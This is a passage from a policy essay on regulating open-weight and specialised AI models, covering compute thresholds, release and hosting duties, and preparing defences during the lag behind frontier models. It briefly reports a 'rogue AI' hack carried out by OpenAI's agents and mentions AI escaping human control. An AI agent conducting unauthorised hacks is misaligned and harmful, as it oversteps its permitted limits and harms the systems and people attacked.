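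Costs would rise if duties became heavier. California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November 2026, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The most uncertain input is r. If half of the dangerous models come from foreign developers who ignore the rules, r halves and the break-even point doubles. Once one open-weight model with a dangerous skill is public, stopping a second prevents little harm, because criminals can use the first. Most of the benefit therefore comes from testing, before release, the first open-weight model to reach a danger level.

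### A separate threshold for biology

The general thresholds miss specialised biological models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and found none. President Biden's order had a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2.

That wording would be easy to get round. If Evo 2's developers had added 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text to its 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, the data would no longer have been primarily biological, and training would still have used only 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Officials would also struggle to verify what data a developer had used.

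Some specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, need so little compute that a compute threshold is useless for them. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical or biological agents. A threshold low enough to cover such programs would also cover much ordinary university research. Caputo's suggested duty to report training on certain sensitive data would be better targeted, though it would still depend on honest reporting.

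The US could enforce a biological threshold against the Arc Institute, which is American, but could do little about a foreign laboratory that had already published its weights. It can still require DNA suppliers in its territory to screen orders.

### Duties when weights are released

Publishing weights is irreversible, which is a good reason to require tests just beforehand, whatever the model's training compute. The developer would have to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and show the results to an independent assessor. Since people upload thousands of minor variants to Hugging Face, a legislature would need to exempt most of them. It could exempt a model if an existing open-weight model was already at least as capable at the dangerous tasks. Deciding which models qualify would still require some testing, and the exemption would do nothing about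 dangerous skills that are already public.

The US government currently does close to the opposite. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the government's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models made by American companies. A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

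Governments could reward safe releases instead of licensing them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading American companies an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars for American open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Both proposals would probably increase the number of capable open-weight models, so their effect on safety depends heavily on how good the evaluations are.

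Only a developer's home government can reliably stop a release. For most leading open-weight models, that government is China's, which already has a "release gate", according to Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). Whether Beijing would use it to protect other countries depends on diplomacy. Once a foreign developer has published the weights, a government can at most use a release duty to punish the developer or influence its next model.

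### Duties on hosts

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it, but pay a company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI or Fireworks to run it on its own servers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing regime it examined used training compute as its trigger and that none put duties on inference, the running of a trained model. A law could make these companies check customers' identities, look for signs of attacks and close accounts.

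American and European governments could enforce such duties on hosts in their own territory, even if the model came from China and its weights were already public. The duties would work best for very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. They would not cover small models that people run at home without a host.

Attackers could also use stolen accounts or a host in another country, including DeepSeek's own service. Identity checks would make stolen accounts less useful only if the checks continued after sign-up. Hosts would also need time to build the verification systems. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight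 Models*).

### Four models under five triggers

The table applies five triggers to four kinds of model. The closed model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in training and belongs to a company with billions in revenue. The large open-weight model resembles Kimi K3, at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer is assumed to have less than $500 million in revenue. The distilled model has 27 billion parameters and used less than 10^25 FLOP. The biological model is Evo 2. The company trigger is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year in research spending. The release duty is assumed to apply to specialised models too.

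| | EU threshold (10^25) | California (10^26, plus revenue test) | Company trigger | Capability trigger | Release duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Full duties | Full duties | Yes | If tests find danger | No |
| Very large open-weight model | Full duties | No | Only if the firm spends $1 billion | If tests find danger | Yes |
| Distilled model under 30 billion parameters | Transparency only, unless designated | No | Only if a large firm made it | If tests find danger | If weights are published |
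| Biological sequence model | Probably not | No | Probably not | If tests cover biology | Yes |

California's revenue test makes no difference to the large open-weight model, because the model is below the compute threshold. The test would matter only for a successor trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The capability trigger could cover every kind of model in the table, but only if someone has already arranged the tests. A release duty would require tests for the three kinds that often have open weights, and a compute or company trigger would require them for the closed frontier model. Using both would still miss a cheap closed model from a small firm. That gap is less serious than missing an open-weight model, because the firm keeps control of a closed one.

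Even when a company is above the threshold, its legal duties may not fit the danger. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI is the kind of company the law was written for.

### Using the lag to prepare

Some people would put less effort into controlling cheap models and more into preparing for them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She agrees that AI could help terrorists cause enormous harm, but thinks a permanent effort to keep models with dangerous abilities from spreading would fail and threaten people's freedom.

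Her reason is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. She asks the reader to imagine nuclear weapons needing less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

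Toner would use the buffer to strengthen defences. Defences against hacking include training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building new security tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from large attacks. Those against biological weapons include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also presents adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* summarises a framework that divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against the first harm and remedying the harm that follows. For automated phishing, that could mean prosecuting the fraudsters, filtering their e-mails and helping victims recover their money.

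The lag this requires depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. If preparing takes T months and open-weight models are L months behind the frontier, defenders need at least T − L months' warning before the frontier model appears. Suppose L is six months, which is within AISI's range for hacking. If software makers and their customers can repair a new class of flaws in five months, they need no advance warning. If water companies need two years to replace outdated systems, they need 18 months' warning. If it takes three years to get DNA suppliers in every major country to screen orders, governments need two and a half years' warning. These preparation times are assumptions, but they suggest that a six-month lag is long enough to repair software and far too short to replace equipment or establish international rules.

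Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping a new model closed for a time and giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights was the same idea on a much smaller scale. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example with trials of how much a model helps novices. Better forecasts are the more promising way to gain years, since a developer's delay does not stop its rivals from catching up.

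Toner judged in 2025 that leading models were already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that preparations should begin. If biological skill kept pace with general capability, open-weight models had caught up with them by January 2026, leaving less than a year to prepare. Whether biological skill did keep pace is unproven, but it would be risky to assume that the time to prepare is still ahead.

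Preparation helps even when a model comes from a foreign developer, because a repaired security flaw or a screened DNA order hinders an attacker whichever model they use. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse. She thinks adaptation would help much less with the danger that AI systems escape human control, for which she considers measures aimed at the largest computing clusters more realistic.
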